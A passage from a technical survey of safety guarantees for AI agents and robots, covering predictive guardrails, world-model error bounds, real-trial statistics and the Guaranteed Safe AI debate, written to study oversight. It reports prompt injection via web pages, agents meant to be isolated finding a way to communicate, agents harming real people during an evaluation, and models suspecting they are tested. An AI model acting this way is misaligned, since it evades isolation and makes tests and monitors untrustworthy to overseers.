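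The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87 to 99 percent, and the share it completed from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. Another guardrail, which judges only the current state, reached 93 percent compliance on both benchmarks. With other predictors, SafePred's compliance on OS-Harm was between 92 and 98 percent, and with one of them the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without a guardrail.

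The evidence that prediction helps is thinnest for delayed harm, which is the reason for predicting at all. The published percentages correspond to 100 OS-Harm tasks, 44 of them with delayed risks. Without a guardrail, the agent followed the rules in 41 of these 44 tasks, and with SafePred it followed them in all 44. It also did so with a general safety prompt, but then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report a 35 percent completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is the rate for the whole benchmark. Their other numbers imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, or 25 percent, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Nearly all of SafePred's improvement therefore comes from tasks with immediate risks, such as planted instructions.

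*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such guardrails work because of their predictions. It compared an agent with no predictor, an agent that could consult a predictor and ignore the answer, and a setup in which the software checked the agent's actions and blocked those with a bad forecast. By default, the same language model served as agent and predictor. The table gives scores out of 100 for digital office work, with safety before the slash and task completion after it.

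| Agent | No prediction | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Advice made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Enforcement made all four safer, by 3 to 10 points, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work, and token use rose to 6.3 times the original. In a second set of tests, which used simulated household tasks, enforcement raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents.

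Some of these differences may be noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's share of confirmed safe successes was 5.5 points lower when its predictor was available, even though it never used the predictor. Unless having the tool available changed the model's behaviour, a difference of that size can arise by chance. The effects of advice on the safety scores in the table are all smaller than 5.5 points.

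Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. Seven language models were often right about whether an action was risky, but they could still miss many of the risky ones. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 percent accurate but detects none of the risky ones. Several models missed considerably more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

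The most revealing experiment replaced the predictions with something else. It used the enforced arrangement with Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks.

| What the guardrail received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The prediction turned into its opposite | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

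The agent scored highest on safety when the predictions were reversed, probably because it got almost nothing done and so had few chances to break a rule. Testing the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, made the agent no safer than the normal predictions did. The agent could still break a rule later in the task, after an action that was harmless in itself, so a more accurate forecast of the next step would not have fixed this guardrail.

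The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A planted instruction is a clear and immediate danger, and an agent that ignores it can return to its task, so a guardrail can improve both safety and completion. The office tasks of Zhao and colleagues also penalise subtler mistakes, such as using a tool or sharing information beyond what the task allows. Chen and colleagues did not test their guardrail with scrambled predictions. Anyone who tests such a system should, because if the agent is just as safe with scrambled predictions, its safety doesn't come from the world model's ability to predict. They should also record how much work the agent completes, alongside its violations.

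## Error bounds for learned world models

The comparisons in the last section measured how often world models were right on tested policies and scenes. An error bound must also cover untested ones. Such bounds exist for learned models, but they depend on quantities that are hard to measure. The best known is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It uses a bound on the error in single predictions to bound the error over a whole run.

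### From one step to a whole run

The lemma treats the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For example, a robot carrying a cup could get a reward of 1 for each step in which the cup is upright, and 0 once it has fallen.

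A discount factor g, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward after t steps by gᵗ. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g), which is 100 for g = 0.99.

Suppose a world model has the same states and actions as the real environment, but its rewards are off by at most a and its next-state probabilities by at most b in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If b = 0.01, the model's probability for any event in the next step is within one percentage point of the true probability.

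Let D be the largest difference between the policy's value in the model and in reality, over all starting states. The immediate reward contributes at most a. The wrong probabilities send the agent to a different next state with a probability of at most b, and since two states differ in value by at most 1/(1 − g), this contributes at most gb/(1 − g). From the next state onwards the two values again differ by at most D, discounted by g. Therefore

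D ≤ a + gb/(1 − g) + gD,

and solving for D gives

D ≤ a/(1 − g) + gb/(1 − g)².

For g = 0.99, a = 0 and b = 0.01, the bound is 99, on a scale that only goes up to 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it is so loose. The derivation lets the model misplace another 1 percent of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They prove that the exact worst case is

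1/(1 − g) − (1 − a)/(1 − g(1 − b)),

or about 50 in this example. It occurs if the real robot never drops the cup, while in the model the cup falls with a probability of 0.01 at each step. The policy's value is then 100 in reality and 50 in the model. Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train the model.

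For safety, the probability of harm within T steps is usually more relevant than a discounted sum. If the model and reality start in the same state and follow the same policy, their next-state probabilities overlap by at least 1 − b, so we can match the two runs so that they move to the same next state with at least that probability. The same holds at each later step as long as the runs have stayed identical. They therefore stay identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − b)ᵀ, and the two probabilities of harm differ by at most 1 − (1 − b)ᵀ.

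| Steps | b = 0.001 | b = 0.0001 | b = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A margin of 1 percent over 1,000 steps thus requires b to be about 0.00001. For small errors the bound is roughly bT, so it grows in proportion to the horizon, like the error of a deterministic model with L = 0. The worst case can happen here too. If the real robot has a 0.001 probability of hitting somebody at each step and the model's robot never hits anybody, the model predicts no harm over 1,000 steps, but the true probability of harm is 63 percent.

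It is also hard to show that b is this small. It takes about 300,000 samples from the same state and action to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event with probability 0.00001, and the lemma requires b to hold in every state.

### Distances between states

Total variation is too strict for positions and images. If a cup is at 20.0 centimetres and the model predicts 20.1, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 centimetres, because it measures the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Bounds based on it can also be tighter when the dynamics bring states closer together. In one common version, the transition error is multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − gK), where g is the discount factor and K limits how much one step can multiply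 the distance between two nearby states. With g = 0.99, 1/(1 − gK) is 100 for K = 1 but only about 2 for K = 0.5.

Distance in centimetres can still be misleading, since a cup just inside the edge of a table and one just beyond it are close together, but only the second will fall. A bisimulation metric instead measures how differently two states behave from now on. It extends approximate bisimulation to random systems. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses a version that depends on labels such as "unsafe". Two states with different labels are at distance 1. Otherwise, their distance is g times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, as measured by the bisimulation metric itself. The definition is circular,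 but only one metric satisfies it.

Suppose that the cup falls in the next step with a probability of 0.1 from state A and 0.2 from state B, and otherwise stays upright forever. Turning A's distribution into B's requires moving a probability of 0.1 from "upright" to "fallen", which are at distance 1. The distance between A and B is therefore 0.1g, or 0.099 for g = 0.99. This is also the difference between their discounted probabilities of failure, in which a failure after t steps is weighted by gᵗ. In general, the metric is an upper bound on that difference.

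### A model small enough to check

Nobody can compute this metric for a realistic environment with continuous states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, instead learn a small model with finitely many states and bound its average distance from the environment. The method works as follows:

1. Train a policy in the environment by ordinary reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error.
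2. Train an encoder, a neural network that turns each state into a string of bits. Some bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", which the encoder copies exactly.
3. Together with the encoder, train a network that predicts the next bit string, and a simplified policy that sees only the bits.
4. Compute the probability of failure in the small model under the simplified policy.

The training rewards bit strings from which another network can reconstruct the recorded transitions. It also minimises two Wasserstein distances. One is between the predicted next bit string and the encoding of what actually came next. The other is between the transitions that the simplified policy produces in the small model and those that the original policy produces in the environment, which brings the simplified policy closer to the original. The guarantee covers only the simplified policy, so that is the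 one to deploy.

The guarantee depends on the transition loss L, which is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next bit string, averaged over the states that the simplified policy visits in the environment. The discounted failure probabilities in the model and in the environment differ by at most gL/(1 − g) on average over the same states, where g is the discount factor. For g = 0.99, this bound is 99L.

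The developer has to estimate L from recorded steps. The 2021 paper takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the bit string that came next, and averages this over all steps. By the paper's formula, about 22,000 steps give the average to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. But bounding the failure probability to within 0.01 requires knowing L to within 0.0001, which takes about 215 million steps. The formula also assumes independent samples, and successive steps of one run are not independent. In a random environment, the estimate is too high even for a perfect model. For example, an exact model of a fair coin gives a probability of 0.5 to whichever side comes up, so the estimate is 0.5 although L is zero.

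Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 method on five standard control tasks. The last column of the table is 99 times the loss.

| Task | States in small model | Upper bound on L | Computed failure probability | Bound on its average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
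| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative in all five tasks. It would be informative only for L below about 0.01. The computed probabilities are also discounted, so a failure after 100 steps has a weight of only 0.37.

The small models are probably much better than these bounds suggest. The simplified policies recovered the performance of the originals, and each policy's value in its small model was within 4.4 of its value in the environment, on a scale up to 100 wide. But this agreement was only measured, like those in the last section. Delgrange and colleagues also found it laborious to simplify policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

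Even if L were tiny, the model could be badly wrong in states that the policy rarely visits, because L is an average over visited states. Suppose a warehouse robot passes a forklift crossing once in 10,000 steps, and the model is completely wrong about what happens there. This adds only 0.0001 to L. To get a guarantee for that crossing alone, one has to divide the average bound by the crossing's share of the visits, which makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

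*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that averages the model's error over the states the policy visits inside the model. To measure that average, a tester would have to put the real system into each of those states.

### When the policy changes

A model's loss measured under one policy can be useless for judging the model under the next policy. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, give an example in which the old policy almost never takes a certain action. The states that action leads to therefore barely affect the loss, and the model predicts a reward of 20 there, while the true reward is negative. The policy that is best according to the model always takes that action.

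One proven bound also covers new policies that stay close to the old one. For every state and action, the new policy's probability of taking that action, divided by the old policy's, must stay below 1/g. With g = 0.99, no action may become more than about 1 percent more likely (from 50 percent to 50.5, for example). With g = 0.9, the limit is about 11 percent. The bound grows with the average episode length.

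On 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm scored as well as or better than two standard ones, and its transition predictions were more accurate than those of the other algorithm that learned a model. However, it only discourages large policy changes, because strictly enforcing the theorem's limit on them is much harder. High scores in these games are therefore not evidence that the theorem's conditions held.

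Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of the error conservative and often static. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a main corridor discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the forklifts there never appeared in its data. Delgrange proposes certificates that the agent updates as it collects data, so that it can treat such a route as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda and not yet a working system.

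Papers on language-model agents sometimes cite these theorems too, but they do not always compute the error terms. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) derive a bound from the simulation lemma and approximate bisimulation, but say that they use it only as motivation and do not estimate the quantities in it.

### Real trials, with and without a model

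A tester can avoid the model's one-step error by running the finished policy in reality and counting failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the failure rate measured over n independent trials is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, 300 trials are enough to estimate the rate to within about 8 percentage points, while estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,400.

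If no trial is unsafe, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. A policy with an unsafe rate of p completes n trials safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,600, this probability is 5 percent when p is 0.19 percent, so the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the unsafe rate is at most 0.19 percent. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 3.1 percent. A robot fleet that performs the task 10,000 times a day could still average 19 unsafe runs a day.

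World models and simulators can reduce the number of real trials needed to evaluate a policy. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random few of them on the real robot. Their estimate is the average score across all simulated scenes plus the average difference, real minus simulated, in the repeated scenes. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80 percent of all simulated scenes, but in the repeated scenes it succeeds in 78 percent of the simulated runs and 70 percent of the real ones. The corrected estimate is then 8 points lower, at 72 percent. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes it wider.

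They tested this with a physics simulator and a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials each time.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easy positions | −0.05 | none |

The simulator helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If the two kinds of score vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. This correlation must hold across scenes for a single policy. The correlations above 0.9 in the last section compare whole policies, so they do not show whether a video model would help here.

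Extra simulated runs do little to rule out rare harm. Suppose a tester sees no harm in a million simulated runs, and none in 300 paired trials, each run both in simulation and on the real robot. The real robot could still cause harm in 1 percent of runs where the simulation shows none, because 300 pairs can miss a rate that low. The tester therefore knows no more about the robot's rate of harm than the 300 real trials alone would show.

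All these figures, like those from random tests of a real plant, hold only if the trials resemble deployment. Badithela and colleagues could meet this condition only approximately. They treated their roughly 120 real objects as representative and took the additional simulated objects from a different collection, after removing those with no real counterpart.

The calculation also assumes a fixed policy and a number of trials chosen in advance. A tester who checks after every trial and stops as soon as the result looks good will certify too many bad policies. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) solves this problem with a test that remains valid whenever the tester stops, and extends the guarantee to an unlimited series of policy updates. The test certifies safety from real data, so a worse simulator only increases the number of real samples needed.

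### Turning recorded errors into a margin

Conformal prediction gives a margin for a learned model's error, similar to the margins control engineers use. Suppose a tester records 99 runs and notes the largest distance between the gripper's predicted and real positions in each. The 95th smallest of these distances is the margin. In the next run, the error stays within the margin with a probability of at least 95 percent, provided the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The model can be any neural network. If the predicted path stays further than the margin from a person's hand, the gripper can touch the hand only if the error exceeds the margin, which has a probability of at most 5 percent.

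A separate margin for each time step takes more data. The simplest way to combine the margins, described in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), is to add up their chances of error. For a total of 5 percent over 100 steps, each step may contribute 0.05 percent, and a margin that strict takes at least 1,999 recorded runs. The paper therefore also considers a bound for the whole run that needs less data.

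The 95 percent is an average over all situations, so a robot that works equally often in 20 kitchens could exceed the margin on every run in one kitchen and never in the others. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to choose the predicted spill probability at which a robot holding a bottle switches to a fallback controller. A threshold chosen this way has the same limitation.

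Planning causes another problem. A planner that uses the model changes which situations arise, so recordings made under an older policy may no longer be representative. To address this, *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) bounds the one-step error of a model that predicts compressed states and also calibrates a region of familiar states for use in planning. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes a safety filter more cautious when the recent prediction error is large. This improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but the method reacts to errors after they appear and offers no formal guarantee.

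A bound for untested states needs an assumption about how quickly the model's error can change between states. If the error is 0.1 at two points a metre apart and can change by at most 2 per metre, it is at most 1.1 halfway between them. Without such a limit, it could be anything, and *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that a method that is always sound must then either decline to answer or return bounds that can be arbitrarily wide. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds a simulator's error over the whole state space with a stated confidence, but its bound also depends on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on a rate of change. The error is the difference between the model and the world, so nobody can work out how quickly it changes from the model alone.

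### Compressing the network itself

Balanced truncation applies directly to some neural networks. A state-space layer contains a linear system like those in the earlier sections, but it advances in discrete steps, and nonlinear functions connect one layer to the next. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) presents CompreSSM, a program that reduces these layers during training. It usually attempts a reduction four times in the first tenth of training. It computes each layer's Hankel singular values, keeps the fewest directions whose values make up a chosen share of the total, such as 90 percent, and continues training with the smaller layers.

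On the image benchmark CIFAR10, this cut the layers from 384 states to about 93. The reduced network classified 85.7 percent of the images correctly, compared with 86.5 percent for the full network and 81.8 percent for one that started at the small size. On three other benchmarks, networks that started small did about as well as the reduced ones or slightly better.

The Enns and Glover bound holds for each layer, but it only limits the difference between the layer just before reduction and just after it. Further training changes the layer and its error. Chahine and colleagues observed that directions that matter little early in training seldom become important later, but they say they cannot prove it. Anyone who wants a certificate should therefore reduce the network after training is finished.

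They give no bound for the whole network, but one is easy to derive. Let p be the H-infinity norm of a layer's linear part, and ε the bound on the error from reducing it. Suppose the nonlinear function after it enlarges the difference between two signals by a factor of at most q. If the reduced layer receives a signal of size s that is already off by e, the old error grows to at most pe in the linear part and the reduction adds at most εs. The error after the layer is therefore at most

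q(pe + εs).

Each later layer thus multiplies the errors from early layers by qp. We take ε = 0.01, q = 1 and signals of size 1 throughout.

| Norm of each layer | Error after 6 layers | Error after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.63 | about 168,000 |

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The factor is then 1 + qp, so the bound grows with depth even if every layer alone shrinks errors. If a network multiplies two signals together, q is finite only if the signals stay within known limits. The theorem does not apply to selective layers, because their matrices depend on the input.

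If the error bound is small enough to serve as a margin, a property proved of the small network also holds for the large one, but not necessarily for the real world. For example, if a large video model shows a cup rising with the gripper after a missed grasp, a small network that closely approximates it will show the same mistake.

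## Which conditions of the control guarantees hold for AI agents

Control engineers' guarantees all depend on conditions. For example, balanced truncation needs a stable linear model, and a peak bound needs an input that stays within limits. How far these guarantees carry over to AI agents depends largely on six conditions. The table shows whether each condition holds for a robot that carries packages through a warehouse among workers and forklifts, and for a software agent that runs a company's web shop using a command line, an email account and internet access.

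| Condition | Warehouse robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| There is a trusted reference model | for its own motion, not for people | for programs the company can copy, not for the rest of the internet |
| Errors die out | mostly, while it follows a path | rarely, except where a backup exists |
| Inputs are bounded | yes, by motors and brakes | in permissions, but not in effect |
| The output captures the harm | for collisions | for a few precise rules |
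| The model includes every channel of influence | nearly | seldom |
| The agent behaves the same in the model as in reality | probably, unless a language model steers it | doubtful |

### Reference models and lasting errors

An engineer can write equations for the robot's wheels, mass and brakes and compare them with measurements, but nobody has such equations for the workers. The software agent's surroundings are easier to model in one respect, because a program is already an exact description of what it does. The company can copy its shop and database and try each command on the copy first. If the copy is complete and up to date, it behaves just like the original. But the company can't copy its payment provider's servers or the customers who read the agent's emails.

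A robot following a marked path corrects its position as it goes, so a two-centimetre wheel slip makes no difference ten metres later. L is therefore negative in the residual bound. That no longer holds when the robot passes a pillar on the left in the model and on the right in reality. Software has hardly any useful measure of closeness, since one stray space in a delete command can permanently remove the wrong folder.

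Backups can partly replace contraction. Suppose the company compares the real system with the prediction after every 20 actions and restores the last backup if they differ. An error then can't carry over into the next 20 actions. If the model mispredicts each action with a probability of 0.001, a block of 20 contains an error with a probability of about 2 percent. But backups don't make an error somewhere in 1,000 actions less likely, and they can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

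### Bounded inputs and measurable harm

The robot's motors limit how hard it can push. The software agent acts through text, and limiting the length of its commands doesn't limit their effect, since a short command can erase a disk. But the company can limit the agent's permissions. If the payment system caps refunds at 1,000 dollars a day, the agent can't lose more than that per day through refunds.

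The control guarantees also require limits on disturbances. An engineer can measure how uneven a floor is and add a margin, because the floor isn't designed to exploit the robot's weak points. But someone who plants instructions in a web page looks for the inputs that the agent handles worst, so measurements on ordinary pages can't be used to set a margin against such attacks.

The robot's sensors can measure the distance to the nearest person, which is enough to detect a collision but not to detect that the robot has parked in front of a fire exit. For the software agent, "no card number leaves the database" is a fairly precise rule, but "never mislead a customer" isn't.

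A simplified model can make this worse because it keeps only what affects the chosen outputs. In the house whose boiler also heats a garden shed, the reduced model leaves out the shed's temperature, which matters if somebody stores solvents there. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in learned models that predict only what a task requires. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. For example, a model trained to predict whether packages arrive on time could treat an aisle with a worker kneeling in it as empty.

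### Missing channels

In Balas's flexible structures, an omitted mode created unwanted feedback only if the sensor picked it up and the actuator excited it. Omitted parts of an agent's surroundings matter in a similar way, when the agent can both observe and affect them. The robot has few points of contact with the world: its wheels, its gripper, a radio link and perhaps the warehouse doors, whereas a software agent with internet access may be able to reach any service that responds to its requests.

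In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A model of 1,200 separate agents leaves out possible communication between 719,400 pairs, and proofs based on it can fail completely. For example, a company might give each of two agents half of a password and prove that neither can learn the other half. That proof holds only while the agents cannot communicate.

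It is often easier to close a channel than to model everything an agent might do through it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming. The assumption that a channel is closed still needs checking, but that is less work than modeling the channel.

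### Agents that suspect a test

A steel rail cools the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model can consider whether its situation is real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports a test in which, in 96 percent of cases, a model considered that it might be in an evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, and it may have the same suspicion in real use. But testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

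Suppose, as a worst case, that the agent behaves perfectly in the 96 percent of tests where it suspects it is being tested, and behaves as in real use in the other 4 percent. A test then reveals a failure only 4 percent as often as real use would. Normally, 299 flawless tests are enough to put the failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Here they put it only below 25 percent, and getting below 1 percent would take about 7,500 flawless tests. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

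A limit that holds for every action the agent could take, such as the cap on refunds, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety guarantees for AI from three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of harm under that model. The AI itself can remain a black box.

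They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI systems to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

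The world model should cover every effect that matters for the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate these effects by allowing for more than can really happen, as engineers do with reachable sets. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to prove safety for every item on the list.

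For the warehouse robot, for example, we can assume that a worker moves in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It must always be able to stop before a worker could reach it.

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Time to stop (s) | Robot travels (m) | Worker travels (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
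| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 3.80 |

If a simple separate program brakes whenever the distance gets too short, the guarantee holds for any policy, including one that can tell when it is being tested, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about what workers intend. But the robot has to slow to 0.46 metres per second to pass a worker one metre away, and within 40 centimetres it may not move at all, although most workers would just walk on. The designers also have to treat every blind corner as if somebody were about to step out.

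Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator, such as a video predictor used to test robots, is at level 1. Level 3 requires cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Physics would then serve as the full-order model that learned world models lack. But they note that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of people.

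They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same formula applies to the one-step error in the simulation lemma, so this guarantee also weakens as n grows. They also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

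Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible because many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume that the AI can carry out complicated plans reliably. To cause harm, however, an AI only has to predict the outcome of the plan it chooses, while the verifier has to bound the outcomes of all the plans it might choose.

### World models written as programs

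A world model written as readable code is easier to audit than a neural network. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write such programs from rules stated in plain language. The work comes largely from the company that develops the software. The programs describe worlds with a few named variables, such as a software team's backlog and its bugs. Each program has to run without violating conditions declared in advance, for instance that no queue has a negative length.

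In three small worlds with known rules, the programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each step directly got none of the 24 completely right. A neural network trained on 10,000 transitions failed on every question about situations far outside its training data, while the programs answered all of them correctly.

These programs are exact only relative to the written rules. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the check, but none was correct in every branch. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error moves into the specification and perception, the step that turns observations into variables. If the warehouse camera misses a worker, the variable "aisle 4 is empty" is wrong, and even a correct program will make a wrong prediction from it.

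Delgrange proposes letting the agent revise these programs while it works. When a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, a language model rewrites the task and the program that describes the warehouse. A model checker then computes the probabilities of outcomes from the program and checks for violations. If there are any, the language model corrects the program. The robot tries the result, collects data and starts again.

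The proposal also draws on safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is better under every model that fits the data. Burohman and colleagues similarly certify all plants consistent with their measurements. If 300 crossings on the delivery robot's shortcut through forklift traffic produce no near miss, the near-miss rate could still be as high as 1 percent. After 30,000 such crossings, it is at most 0.01 percent (both with 95 percent confidence), and the verifier might accept the shortcut. But somebody has to make those crossings safely first, perhaps at walking pace, and the certificate has to lapse when the forklift schedule changes.

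### What the critics dispute

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to show that certain bugs could not make the lander's software fail, but that proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent. Dickson adds that despite enormous investment, self-driving cars come without any proof that they will not crash.

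Dickson notes that structural engineers also use models to design bridges, but treat the results as estimates, not guarantees. This differs less from control engineering than it seems to, because a control engineer's proof is also about a model, and measurements have to supply a margin for the difference between the model and reality. The dispute is over whether anyone can find such a margin for the dangers that worry people most.

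Dickson thinks the physical world can't be modeled accurately enough for these guarantees to hold for AI agents. Predicting whether a new virus harms people would take a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The starting data for a whole body are also missing, and mapping just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals for such guarantees would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

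Defenders answer that the proposals don't need all this. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), replied to Dickson that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Another reader objected that the proposals include much narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof can cover comparing an order with a list of known sequences, because that is a problem about symbols, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

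People are harder to model than lists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, describes the approach as addressing AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. One critic, commenting on the reply, asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The braking rule works because a worker's speed has a useful limit. There is no such limit on what a persuaded reader might do after an email, so a sound model would have to include nearly every kind of harm, and the verifier would block every email. Restricting the agent to a narrow set of outputs, such as delivery dates or prices, would make a proof possible again, but the agent would be much less useful.

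### Monitors and fallbacks

Another response is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. In Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a certified system can consist of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor performs model invalidation while the system runs, by checking whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment.

When a guarantee depends on a model, monitoring can reveal that the model no longer fits. A critic objected in the discussion of Ammann's reply that monitoring is an excellent idea but pointless if one really has a guarantee, which would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional. Monitoring helps only if the alarm comes in time and the fallback is safe even though the model was wrong.

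Neither is certain. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and a worker 1.85 metres away suddenly runs towards it at 4 metres per second, twice the assumed limit. The robot brakes as planned but is still moving at 0.65 metres per second when they meet. The monitor can report that the assumption was wrong, but the robot is already braking. A monitor also can't detect messages on a channel it doesn't observe.

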